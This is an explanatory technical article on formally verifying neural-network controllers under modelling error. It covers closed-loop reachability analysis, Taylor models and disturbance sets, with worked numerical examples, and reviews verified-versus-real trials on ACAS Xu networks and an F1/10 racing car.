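# Formal verification of neural-network controllers under modelling error: uncertainty sets, statistical bounds and their limits

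## What a closed-loop proof shows, and where the model enters

A neural-network controller is a trained network that turns measurements, or an estimate of a system's state, into control commands such as a steering angle or a turn rate. Engineers have built them for cars, drones and aircraft collision avoidance. Formal verification of such a controller means proving mathematically that the system it controls never enters a state that the engineers have declared unsafe. Unlike a trial, which tests one case, a proof covers every case in a range. But the proof is about a model of the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings, so it does not cover modelling error, which is any difference between that model and the real system.

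### The loop and the safety question

The plant is the physical system under control, represented by its equations of motion. Plant and controller form a closed loop because each acts on the other. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a verification tool of the same name, describes the usual version: the controller reads the plant's state at fixed intervals, computes a command and holds it constant until the next reading. The interval might be a tenth of a second for a car-following system and is typically one second for aircraft collision avoidance.

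Safety verification checks whether any trajectory from a given set of initial states enters a given set of unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also includes a goal in its definition of safety. Every trajectory must reach the goal set at some step within the horizon (the length of time that the guarantee covers), and no trajectory may enter the unsafe set at any step. The paper's model also adds an unknown perturbation from a fixed set at each step, so one state leads to a set of possible next states.

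### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the research on verifying neural networks leaves out the plant. A typical result covers a single execution of the network, proving that every input in one range gives an output in another. The favourite test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports an alternative that replaces the tables with 45 networks taking up about 3 megabytes.

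One property that researchers have checked on these networks is, roughly, that the network commands a turn if the other aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) explains that this property does not establish safety, because whether two aircraft collide depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn command and on what the network advises each second afterwards.

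Bak and Tran then checked the closed loop under favourable assumptions: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Working backwards from every possible collision, their search usually took less than a minute to find a starting position from which the networks' advice leads to a near mid-air collision. In one case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advice turns it back. Random simulation would have found few such cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 on average. For aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so nearly every batch contained none.

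Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for a narrower range, with the controlled aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to a modified system that rounds the state to a grid before running the networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the collision zone, a circle 1,000 feet wide, in less than half a second, so in principle a collision could fall between two checks. They note that known techniques would close this gap by enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks. Even a correct proof of the right kind of property comes with conditions like these, and readers need to know them as well as the result.

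Specification is another reason to work on the whole loop. Aviation standards have engineers break the requirements for a system down into a complete specification for each part. Clavière and colleagues argue that nobody can usually write one for a neural network, because its "specification" is a collection of training examples, which leaves open what the network should do everywhere else. A requirement on the whole loop, such as keeping two aircraft 500 feet apart, is easy to write down.

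### Reachability analysis, step by step

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in, from any allowed initial state and under any allowed disturbance. If none of the reachable sets up to the time horizon meets the unsafe set, the model is safe for that period. Tools such as POLAR use reachable sets to check safety.

1. Start from the set of states possible at the beginning of a control step, and compute a set that contains every command the network could output for them.
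2. Run the plant's equations forward for one control interval from all those states and commands together, storing sets that cover the moments in between as well.
3. Test whether any stored set overlaps the unsafe set.
4. Take the set at the end of the interval as the start of the next step, and repeat.

These sets can rarely be computed exactly. For nonlinear plants, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. An exact method exists for linear plants controlled by networks of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise), but it takes a lot of computation when the set of starting states is large. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If this set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true one. If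 it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because those states may all lie outside the true set.

Clavière and colleagues define two standard terms. A method is sound if it declares something correct only when it is correct, and complete if it declares something incorrect only when it is incorrect. Over-approximation makes a method sound but incomplete. Simulation has the opposite strength because it can reveal a collision, but no number of collision-free runs can rule one out.

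The surplus can be very large. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, describes a spacecraft-docking task where the simulated runs look stable but one tool's computed set grows so large that the verdict is "unknown". This happens because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, including its surplus.

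### A worked example

Take a plant with a single state variable x, whose next value is x' = 1.1x + u, where u is the command. Without control, x drifts away from zero by ten per cent a step. The controller is a network of two ReLU neurons, one fed with x and the other with −x, and its output is

u = −0.6 · ReLU(x) + 0.6 · ReLU(−x),

which equals −0.6x for every x. The closed loop is therefore x' = 0.5x. Let the system start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1, and let every state with |x| above 1.2 be unsafe. The true reachable set halves at each step, from a radius of 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, and the system is obviously safe.

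The four steps can be carried out with plain intervals. The state lies in [−1, 1], and the network's exact output range is [−0.6, 0.6]. Feeding both into the plant gives 1.1 · [−1, 1] + [−0.6, 0.6] = [−1.7, 1.7]. The radius of 1.7 exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the method raises an alarm after one step. The alarm is false because adding the intervals treats x and u as unrelated, which allows the state x = 1 to occur with the command u = +0.6. The controller commands −0.6 at that state.

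*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes using only the controller's output range as treating the controller as an adversary. In the paper's example, the plant has two state variables and settles to zero even with the controller switched off; a linear controller only makes it settle faster. Yet a method that uses only the output range cannot find any box around zero that it can prove the system never leaves. At the top edge of such a box the controller pushes down, but the method must also allow for the command that belongs to the bottom edge, which pushes up hard enough to carry the state out. Once the analysis includes how the command depends on the state, it can verify a whole family of such boxes.

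A Taylor model records how the command depends on the state, up to a bounded error, whereas an interval records only which values the command can take. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial p that approximates a function f on some domain, together with an interval I, called the remainder, such that f(x) lies within p(x) + I for every x in the domain.

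Classical Taylor models need smooth functions, and a ReLU has a corner at zero. Huang and colleagues get round this by drawing a polynomial through values of the ReLU and lowering it until the errors above and below balance. In the simplest case, a straight line on [−1, 1], the result is ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. The mirrored neuron gives −0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. Put both into the formula for u and the constants cancel, leaving u = −0.6x ± 0.3. The plant then gives

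x' = 1.1x − 0.6x ± 0.3 = 0.5x ± 0.3,

so the radius after one step is 0.8, and there is no alarm. The true radius is 0.5. The surplus of 0.3 arises because the method bounds each neuron separately; in truth the two errors are always equal and cancel.

The remainder is itself an interval, and if the next step handles it as one, the calculation repeats the earlier mistake on a smaller scale. It multiplies the remaining 0.3 by 1.1 through the plant and by 0.6 through the controller, then adds the results when it should subtract them. Carrying the remainder along as a named unknown allows the subtraction. The table gives the radius under each treatment.

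| Step | True set | Plain intervals | Taylor model, remainder as interval | Taylor model, remainder as named unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.89 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4.91 | 1.7 | 0.51 |

If the remainders are handled carelessly, the false alarm still occurs, only two steps later. Huang and colleagues warn that a Taylor model reduces to interval analysis when its remainder grows too large. POLAR slows that growth by keeping remainders in symbolic form through the linear parts of the network.

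A cruder remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and treat each separately. With four equal pieces, even plain intervals shrink to a radius of 0.8 after one step. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Splitting each of a drone's twelve variables into four produces almost 17 million pieces. Akinwande and colleagues combine selective splitting with bounds that preserve the link between one time step and the next. They still call scalability the central obstacle, since current tools cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

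### Where the "if" can fail

All of this reasoning concerned the model x' = 1.1x + u. A finished proof shows that if the real system behaves as the model does, it stays out of the unsafe set up to the horizon. The proof provides no evidence for that assumption, which trials of a verified racing car on a real track do test. The assumption holds as long as the model allows everything the real system does, even if the two don't match exactly. Engineers can therefore make it easier to satisfy by allowing more behaviours in the model, but this enlarges the reachable sets and makes the proof harder.

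The "if" can fail in five places: dynamics, sensing, timing and actuation, arithmetic, and starting conditions or surroundings.

The equations of motion may be wrong. If the factor 1.1 in the example is really 1.9, the same controller gives x' = 1.3x, and a state at 1 becomes unsafe in one step. Published test problems are often far from any real machine. For example, one pendulum in the competition of Sasaki and colleagues has no friction and a gravitational constant of 1. Such problems are adequate for comparing tools, but verifying a controller on them does not establish that it is safe on hardware. To account for errors in the dynamics, one can prove safety for every disturbance in a bounded set and fit that set to measured behaviour.

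Sensing is harder to put into equations. Geng and colleagues model a loop in which the state produces a measurement, such as a camera image, through a process nobody knows exactly. A perception network turns the measurement into an estimate of the state, and the controller acts on that estimate. Physical models of cameras and of LiDAR (distance measurement by laser) are manageable but miss effects like reflected beams. Learned models that generate artificial images capture more, but proofs that include them scale badly, and whether the images resemble reality is an open question. In the example, a sensor that reads 1.5 too low makes the controller move the state from 1 to 1.4. One approach is to write the estimate as the true value plus an error, and to use a statistical bound on that error, computed from recorded runs, in the proof.

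Delays and imperfect actuators disrupt the timing of the loop. Clavière and colleagues allow the controller up to a full period to compute, so each command takes effect one period after the measurement it is based on. They still assume that the plant reacts instantly to a new command, which they admit is "not quite realistic". immrax, a tool in the 2026 competition, treats the controller as acting continuously instead of holding each command between samples, so it analyses a slightly different loop from the other tools. In the example, if the first command arrives only after two steps, a state that starts at 1 has already drifted to 1.21, past the limit. When a human carries out the command, the result can depend on how that person is assumed to act. In a vertical collision-avoidance task, for one starting rate of descent, the tool CORA verified safety for a pilot who picks the middle of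 the allowed accelerations but found a violation for a pilot who picks the worst. Engineers can write such delays and choices into the model, or enlarge the disturbance set until it covers them.

Proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. The weight 0.6 in the example controller has no exact binary form, so an ordinary processor cannot compute the controller exactly as written. Rounding affects the verification tool as well as the vehicle. Bak and Tran note that floating-point errors can make network-verification algorithms unsound, in which case a "safe" result no longer guarantees that even the model is safe. Rigorous bounds on rounding error and checks on the program that actually runs address this failure.

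Finally, the system may start outside the assumed set, or its surroundings may do something that the model excludes. Clavière and colleagues assume that an intruder first appears at 8,000 feet, moves at one fixed speed and never turns. In the competition's car-following task, the car ahead brakes on one fixed command, so the proof doesn't cover harder braking. In the example, a single outside push of 0.8 moves the state from 1 to 1.3. A runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold, can catch the violations its designers thought to check for, and trials of the whole system can reveal some that nobody wrote down.

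## A verified racing car on a real track

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, directly tested whether a safety proof carries over to a real system. They used an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that many research groups use. They trained neural networks to steer it from LiDAR readings alone, tried to prove each network safe in a model of a hallway, and then drove the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions. The experiment is early and small, but it ran controllers with a finished closed-loop proof on the same hardware as controllers without one.

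### The model and the property

The plant model is a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as two wheels in line and ignores the forces on the tyres. Its state consists of the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ. With u for the throttle and δ for the steering angle, the equations are

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = −1.633v + 1.633 · 0.2 · (u − 4)

dθ/dt = v tan(δ) / 0.45

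where 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. The throttle stays at 16, so the speed settles at 0.2 · (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s and the network controls only the steering. At the steering limit of 15 degrees, the model car turns on a radius of about 1.7 m. A fuller bicycle model includes a slip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it moves. Ivanov and colleagues set this to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula, and they saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds.

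The sensing model is also idealised. A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees, each giving the distance to the first obstacle, up to 5 m. In the model, a ray's reading is the perpendicular distance to the wall it hits, divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and that perpendicular. This makes some readings very sensitive to the car's heading. If a wall is 1 m away and the car turns by one degree, a ray at 75 degrees to the perpendicular lengthens from 3.86 m to 4.13 m, while the reading of a ray that hits the wall squarely changes by less than a millimetre. Near a corner, a small turn can also move a ray from one wall to another, and the analysis must then follow each possibility as a separate path.

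Most of the controllers read 21 rays ten times a second and have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The group trained them in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. Each step without a crash added 10 points to the reward, and a crash subtracted 100. Large steering commands outside the turns also reduced the reward, because smooth steering is easier to verify. The group trained twelve 21-ray networks, three for each combination of size and algorithm. The two algorithms were DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and TD3, a variant designed for more stable training.

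The goal is to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm-wide range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to take a right-angle turn. Neither the equations of motion nor the LiDAR model includes a disturbance, so the proof applies only to a car and a sensor that match them exactly.

### What the tool could prove

The group produced the proofs with Verisig, a tool Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) had introduced a year earlier in *Verisig*. It rewrites the network as a hybrid system, which is a set of differential equations with switches between modes. This works for networks of tanh neurons because tanh satisfies a simple differential equation, tanh′ = 1 − tanh². Verisig then combines the network with the plant and passes the result to Flow*, a reachability tool based on Taylor models. The group could not encode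 the LiDAR model in any of the other tools then available.

To limit the over-approximation, they cut the starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and tried to verify each one separately. If that failed, they used pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, stopping after ten hours at the finest setting. Verisig verified ten of the twelve 21-ray controllers. It ran out of time on the other two, so those results are inconclusive.

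Verifying one of the DDPG controllers with 128 neurons per layer took 100 pieces at an average of 16,758 seconds each, or about 465 hours of processor time for 7 seconds of driving. For the verified 21-ray controllers, between 8 and 20 per cent of the computing time went on the network and the rest on modelling the car and its LiDAR.

The tool could handle at most about 40 of the 1,081 rays, and that many only with the smaller network. With 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer, it finished all but two of the 100 pieces, which the group stopped after 24 hours. It did not finish with 128 neurons per layer at 41 rays, or with either network size at 61.

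### Trials in the hallway

Each of the twelve controllers drove ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a looser test than the 0.3 m margin in the proof. The table shows the verification results alongside the trial results.

| Controller (algorithm, neurons per layer, number) | Piece size at which the proof succeeded | Safe runs of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs of 10, unmodified |
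|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | no proof | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | no proof | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
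| TD3 128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| All | | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

Together, the verified controllers crashed 10 times in the covered hallway and 36 times in the unmodified one, where one controller crashed in every run and another in eight out of ten. If the tool is sound, each crash means that the real car, sensor or hallway violated an assumption of the proof.

In an earlier preprint of the study, Ivanov and colleagues report proofs for only seven of the twelve controllers, with four timeouts and one crash of the verification software. They also report nine safe runs for TD3 128, no. 2 in the unmodified hallway instead of the later version's five, which brings the total to 76 of 120. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that reused the recorded runs, lists that controller as 90 per cent safe,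 which agrees with the preprint. The comparison below therefore uses both versions.

### Did verification predict safe driving?

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the runs in the covered hallway that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". They cite the fact that only about 10 per cent of those runs were unsafe, spread evenly across the networks. But an even spread is evidence against a correlation, since the networks without a proof crashed no more often than the rest.

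| Safe runs | Controllers with a proof | Controllers without |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces covered, published version | 90 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| Surfaces covered, preprint | 64 of 70 | 45 of 50 |
| Unmodified hallway, published version | 64 of 100 | 8 of 20 |
| Unmodified hallway, preprint | 47 of 70 | 29 of 50 |

In the unmodified hallway, the verified controllers had a higher share of safe runs than the others, 64 per cent against 40 in the published version and 67 against 58 in the preprint. These samples are small. The 40 per cent is the average of two controllers, one safe in eight of its ten runs and the other in none, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of a controller's crash rate.

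The training algorithm is a more serious problem for the comparison, because verified controllers did no better than unverified ones trained with the same algorithm, in either the published version or the preprint. In the published version, all six TD3 controllers have a proof, and they were safe in 50 of 60 unmodified runs, against 22 of 60 for DDPG. Among the DDPG controllers, those with a proof were safe in 14 of 40 runs and those without in 8 of 20. In the preprint, DDPG controllers with a proof were safe in 2 of 20 runs and those without in 20 of 40, while TD3 controllers with a proof were safe in 45 of 50 and those without in 9 of 10.

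None of this contradicts the proofs, and an inconclusive verification result was not a strong reason to expect a controller to crash more. The counts support the weaker claim that verified controllers were usually safe when the hallway resembled the model, but they can't show that they were safe because they had been verified.

How hard a controller was to verify may indicate more about its safety on the real car than whether it passed. A network that can be verified only when the range of starting positions is split into smaller pieces is probably more sensitive to its inputs, because small differences at the start grow into large ones and enlarge the reachable sets. In simulation, the paths of DDPG 64, no. 1 and DDPG 128, no. 2 changed drastically with the starting position, while those of TD3 64, no. 1 and TD3 128, no. 1 did not. On the real car in the unmodified hallway, these two DDPG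 controllers were safe in 0 and 4 of 10 runs, and the two TD3 controllers were safe in 9 of 10 each.

Across all twelve controllers in the published version, those verified at 0.5 cm were safe in 52 of 70 unmodified runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2 cm and 8 of 20 for those without a proof. The training algorithm is still a confound, because six of the seven controllers verified at 0.5 cm are TD3 networks and the seventh, DDPG 64, no. 2, was safe in only two runs. (The preprint lists that controller as needing 0.2 cm.) Still, a network's sensitivity to its inputs matters on any track, whereas a "safe" verdict applies only to the modelled track.

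### Reflected rays

Most of the trouble came from the LiDAR. When a shiny surface deflects a laser ray, the sensor detects nothing in that direction, so a wall 1 m away can read as 5 m of open space. With the car standing still at a known position, more than 90 per cent of the non-reflected readings were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. Covering the shiny surfaces removed most of the faults, but a faulty scan still caused at least one crash in the covered hallway.

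Ivanov and colleagues then added the fault to their simulator by dropping five of the 21 rays at random around the turn. The four controllers from the sensitivity comparison were now safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs. This is nearly the same ranking as in the real hallway, where they had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The group had modelled the fault on a scan from a real crash, so this is an explanation after the fact, but it is still good evidence that missing rays caused the crashes.

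Even after reproducing the fault, the group could not train a network that was robust to it with the algorithms they used. The original training had already included random starting positions and measurement noise, but a reflection can shift a reading by metres, far more than ordinary noise does. Proving a controller safe would be difficult for the same reason, because any disturbance set that includes such large errors allows a nearby wall to look like open hallway.

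### Later work on the same car

Waite and colleagues returned to this problem with 115 of the recorded runs. They trained a classifier to predict, from the car's position and the ideal scan, which rays a reflection would affect, and set those rays to the maximum range. They trained a second network, a denoiser, to turn a faulty scan into something close to the ideal one before the controller receives it. With both in the loop, they verified that TD3 64, no. 2 gets safely round the turn from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range. They split the proof into 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average, or 2.8 years of processor time in total.

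This brings the sensor faults into the proof, but the guarantee now depends on a learned model of them. There were too few runs to set any aside for testing that model. Its effect on the steering command was accurate on average, but at some moments the error equalled the full 30-degree steering range. In simulations with this noise model and no denoiser, four of the old controllers were safe in 88, 92, 98 and 29 per cent of runs, compared with 80, 90, 90 and 0 per cent on the real car. The model therefore overestimated safety for all four, most of all for the worst controller. Waite and colleagues describe all four as previously verified, although both versions of the 2020 study list two of them as unfinished. They left trials of the newly verified system on a real platform to future work.

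Other researchers have used statistics instead of a worst-case proof. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) estimates from sampled trajectories how close a controller comes to breaking a safety constraint, and the F1/10 car is one of its examples. Geng and colleagues statistically bound the LiDAR perception error of a one-tenth-scale car, but a conventional controller steers the car.

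*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, a study by a different group (Hamilton, Musau and colleagues), provides hardware evidence on the role of training, though it includes no formal verification. Four networks that read nine LiDAR distances drove the same type of car. All four completed 30 simulated runs on the main training track without a collision. On the real track, the DDPG network crashed in all ten runs before finishing the first turn. A network trained with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, never drove head-on into the side of the track, but bumped along it about five times a run. The other two networks had learned to imitate a path-following program. The one trained on a single track had no collisions, and the one trained on three tracks crashed every time. With only one network per method, luck in training could explain some of these differences.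 But the results fit the 2020 figures, in which real crashes differed much more between training algorithms than between networks with and without a proof.

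## Proving safety for every disturbance in a bounded set

The proofs for the racing car assumed no error in the car's motion or its sensor, so they did not cover the real car when reflected rays caused sensor errors. Robust verification allows for such errors in the model. The model gives a set of possible next states instead of one, and the proof must hold for all of them.

### The robust problem

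Write the plant's next state as

x' = f(x, u, p) + w,

where u is the controller's command, p is a constant of the model such as mass or friction, and w is a disturbance, an unknown addition to the state. Engineers fix a range for p and a bounded set W for w. The closed loop is robustly safe if no allowed start, no value of p in its range and no sequence of disturbances from W leads to an unsafe state within the horizon.

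The disturbance can represent modelling error as well as a physical push such as a gust of wind. If the real system's next state always differs from f(x, u, p) by some element of W, the proof covers the real trajectory, whether the difference comes from wind, a worn tyre or a wrong equation. The guarantee no longer holds once the difference at any step falls outside W.

In a reachability analysis, the disturbance adds one operation to each step. The tool first computes the set A of states that the undisturbed model can reach, then adds every element of W to every element of A. The result is the Minkowski sum,

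A ⊕ W = {a + w : a in A, w in W}.

When the reachable states and the disturbances are both intervals centred on zero, adding the disturbances to the states means adding the radii. The next step starts from this larger set, so the closed loop acts on earlier disturbances before new ones are added. Their effect shrinks if the loop pulls states towards zero and grows if it drives states apart.

### The worked example with a disturbance

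The earlier example had the closed loop x' = 0.5x, starting states with |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states with |x| above 1.2. Now suppose that engineers know the plant's factor of 1.1 only to within 0.2, and that something also pushes the state by up to 0.4 at each step:

x' = (0.5 + d)x + w, with |d| ≤ 0.2 and |w| ≤ 0.4.

If the radius of the reachable set is r, the next radius is 0.7r + 0.4. Starting from 1, the radii are 1.1, 1.17 and 1.219, so the system can exceed the limit of 1.2 at the third step. This violation is not a false alarm, because starting at x = 1 with d = 0.2 and w = 0.4 at every step produces exactly these values. A proof covering only two steps would have been correct but would have missed the failure at the third.

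With |w| ≤ 0.3, the next radius is again 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A state that starts in [−1, 1] therefore stays there for ever, which makes the interval an invariant set.

The form of the uncertainty matters as well as its size. Engineers could drop d and treat the error in the factor as an extra push. Within the safe region that error is at most 0.2 · 1.2 = 0.24, so the total push is at most 0.54 and the next radius is 0.5r + 0.54. The radii then rise towards 1.08 instead of staying at 1. The system is still provably safe, but with a smaller margin, because the extra push can now take its full value even near zero, where an error in the factor has almost no effect.

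### Constant errors and changing errors

An unknown mass keeps one value for the whole run, but wind can change from step to step, and a changing disturbance can push the state much further than a constant one. Suppose the example has a more aggressive controller, u = −1.6x, and the factor of 1.1 is again exact. The closed loop is then x' = −0.5x + w, which overshoots zero at every step. A constant push of 0.4 brings the state to rest at about 0.27 (0.4 / 1.5). A push that alternates between 0.4 and −0.4 in time with the overshoot keeps the state swinging between 0.8 and −0.8, three times as far from zero.

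A tool can distinguish the two cases by using one variable for the disturbance at every step or a separate variable for each step. After many steps, the state is the latest disturbance, minus half the one before, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. With a single variable, the terms partly cancel and the state is two thirds of the disturbance. With separate variables, the terms can all have the same sign, so the worst-case size of the state is twice the disturbance bound.

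It is therefore sound, if sometimes overly cautious, to treat a constant error as a changing one, whereas treating a changing error as constant can miss real failures. The unicycle problem in the 2026 competition, a simple model of a car, includes an error in the acceleration. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tool JuliaReach models this error as a constant of unknown value. Akinwande and colleagues allow it to take a new value at each of the 50 steps, so their proof covers more cases, although the error is so small that the choice hardly affects the result here.

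### Why uncertainty makes proofs harder

Disturbances and the surplus from over-approximation both use up the same safety margin. In the example with |w| ≤ 0.3, the true radius never exceeds 1. But the Taylor model from the earlier calculation has a surplus of 0.3 at the first step, so its radius is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.3, which causes a false alarm. The same surplus caused no false alarm without the disturbance.

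Splitting the starting set, the usual way to reduce surplus, is also less effective against disturbances because they arrive later. With |w| ≤ 0.4, even a system that starts at zero can pass 1.2 at the seventh step. To reduce surplus from later disturbances, a tool has to split the disturbances or the states at later steps. The unicycle problem has four unknown starting values and 50 unknown disturbances, which are far too many to split them all.

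Some uncertainty is a set of discrete choices rather than a continuous range, so the analysis branches. In the competition's vertical collision-avoidance problem, VerticalCAS, the pilot has up to three possible accelerations after each advisory, which gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over ten steps. The specification requires safety for every choice, but the three tools that attempted the problem fixed one rule for choosing. Under the "worst" rule, the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. This does not necessarily produce the worst sequence, because a different acceleration at one step could lead to worse advisories from the networks later.

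A violation under either rule disproves the full specification, so the results show that three of the four starting rates of descent, 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, are unsafe. At the fourth, 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved safety for a pilot who follows the middle rule and for one who follows the worst rule, but thousands of other possible sequences remain unchecked.

Perception also adds unknowns. Akinwande and colleagues describe an emergency-braking system whose camera images come from a generative network with four unknown inputs, each at most 0.01 in magnitude and redrawn at every step. In earlier work on this system, Cai, Fan and Bak combined several control steps into one large network and verified that network. They could combine at most three steps, which left 38.7 per cent of the state space neither proven safe nor shown to be unsafe.

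### How current tools keep the sets small

CORA, one of the competition tools, represents states by polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a set of the form

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each a can be any number from −1 to 1. If the disturbance set has this form too, the tool computes the Minkowski sum exactly by appending the disturbance's vectors to the list. The list grows at every step, so tools eventually merge some of the vectors, which brings back some surplus. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the a's. It can therefore describe curved sets, such as the possible positions of a car whose heading is uncertain.

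For each network output, CROWN-Reach computes two linear functions of the state, one that never exceeds the output and one that never falls below it. It then inserts these bounds into a Taylor model of the plant. Like the named unknowns in the worked example, the linear functions preserve the link between state and command. They take little computation on graphics processors, even for large networks.

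Akinwande and colleagues extend the linear bounds to the plant, so that one method covers the whole loop. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, works as follows.

1. Unroll the loop into one large graph, with a copy of the controller and the plant for every time step. The inputs are the starting state and one disturbance per step.
2. Bound each nonlinear part of the plant between two linear functions, just as for the neurons.
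3. Pass these bounds through the graph to get bounds on the states at later steps.
4. If the bounds do not settle the question, split the problem in two. The split can divide the range of a state variable at any step, or the input range of a neuron. The algorithm estimates which split would tighten the result most.
5. Repeat for each part until every part is proven safe or one yields a counterexample.

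This procedure is a form of branch and bound, the standard approach for verifying networks in isolation. Its new feature is that it can split a state in the middle of the run. In a test with 96 parts, splitting at all steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting set alone, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER computed usable results for ten, CORA for eight and immrax for seven. No tool solved the other two, the quadrotor and the spacecraft docking. On the unicycle, the only problem with a disturbance, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which fit badly when the set rotates as the vehicle turns.

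The comparison needs some care because the CLIPPER team adapted the other tools to discrete time. CROWN-Reach failed on the unicycle and car-following problems in the team's tests but solved both in the 2026 competition, which uses continuous time. Most of the error that mattered on these problems came from the plant, so CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons could switch between on and off during a first pass.

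### Errors in the measured state

An error in the measured state reaches the plant through the controller, which can magnify it. If the example controller reads x + e instead of x, it commands −0.6(x + e), and the closed loop becomes x' = 0.5x − 0.6e. A measurement error of 0.5 then has the same effect as a push of 0.3, or 0.8 with the more aggressive controller. For a neural network, the magnification varies from state to state, so a single disturbance set represents the effect of measurement error poorly.

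*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles this error by working backwards from the unsafe states. In the example with |e| ≤ 1.2, the error can push the state by up to 0.72. A state is safe after one step if 0.5|x| + 0.72 ≤ 1.2, so |x| can be at most 0.96. To be safe for two steps, it must land within 0.96 after the first, so |x| can be at most 0.48. No state is safe for three steps, since even x = 0 can land at 0.72, outside 0.48. If the error is at most 1, however, every state within the limit of 1.2 stays within it forever. A modest increase in the error bound can therefore change the result from every state within the limit being safe to none being safe.

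For a plant in continuous time, the method has four steps.

1. Combine the plant f, the controller π and the measurement error into one system, h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(x + e), d). Its only inputs are the disturbance d and the error e.
2. Choose a function l(x) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. The usual choice is the distance to the unsafe set.
3. Define the value V(x, t) as the lowest l that the worst errors and disturbances can force between time t and the end of the horizon. At the end, V equals l.
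4. Compute V backwards in time on a grid of states by solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. At each grid point, the solver needs the d and e that make V fall fastest. This minimum rate of change is called the Hamiltonian.

A state with positive V at the start is safe under every allowed error. The remaining states form the backward reachable tube. When the controller is simple, the solver can find the worst error exactly. When it is a neural network, a network verifier computes bounds on the commands for all allowed errors, and the solver takes the worst command within those bounds. This method is still sound, but it may make the tube too large and so reject safe states.

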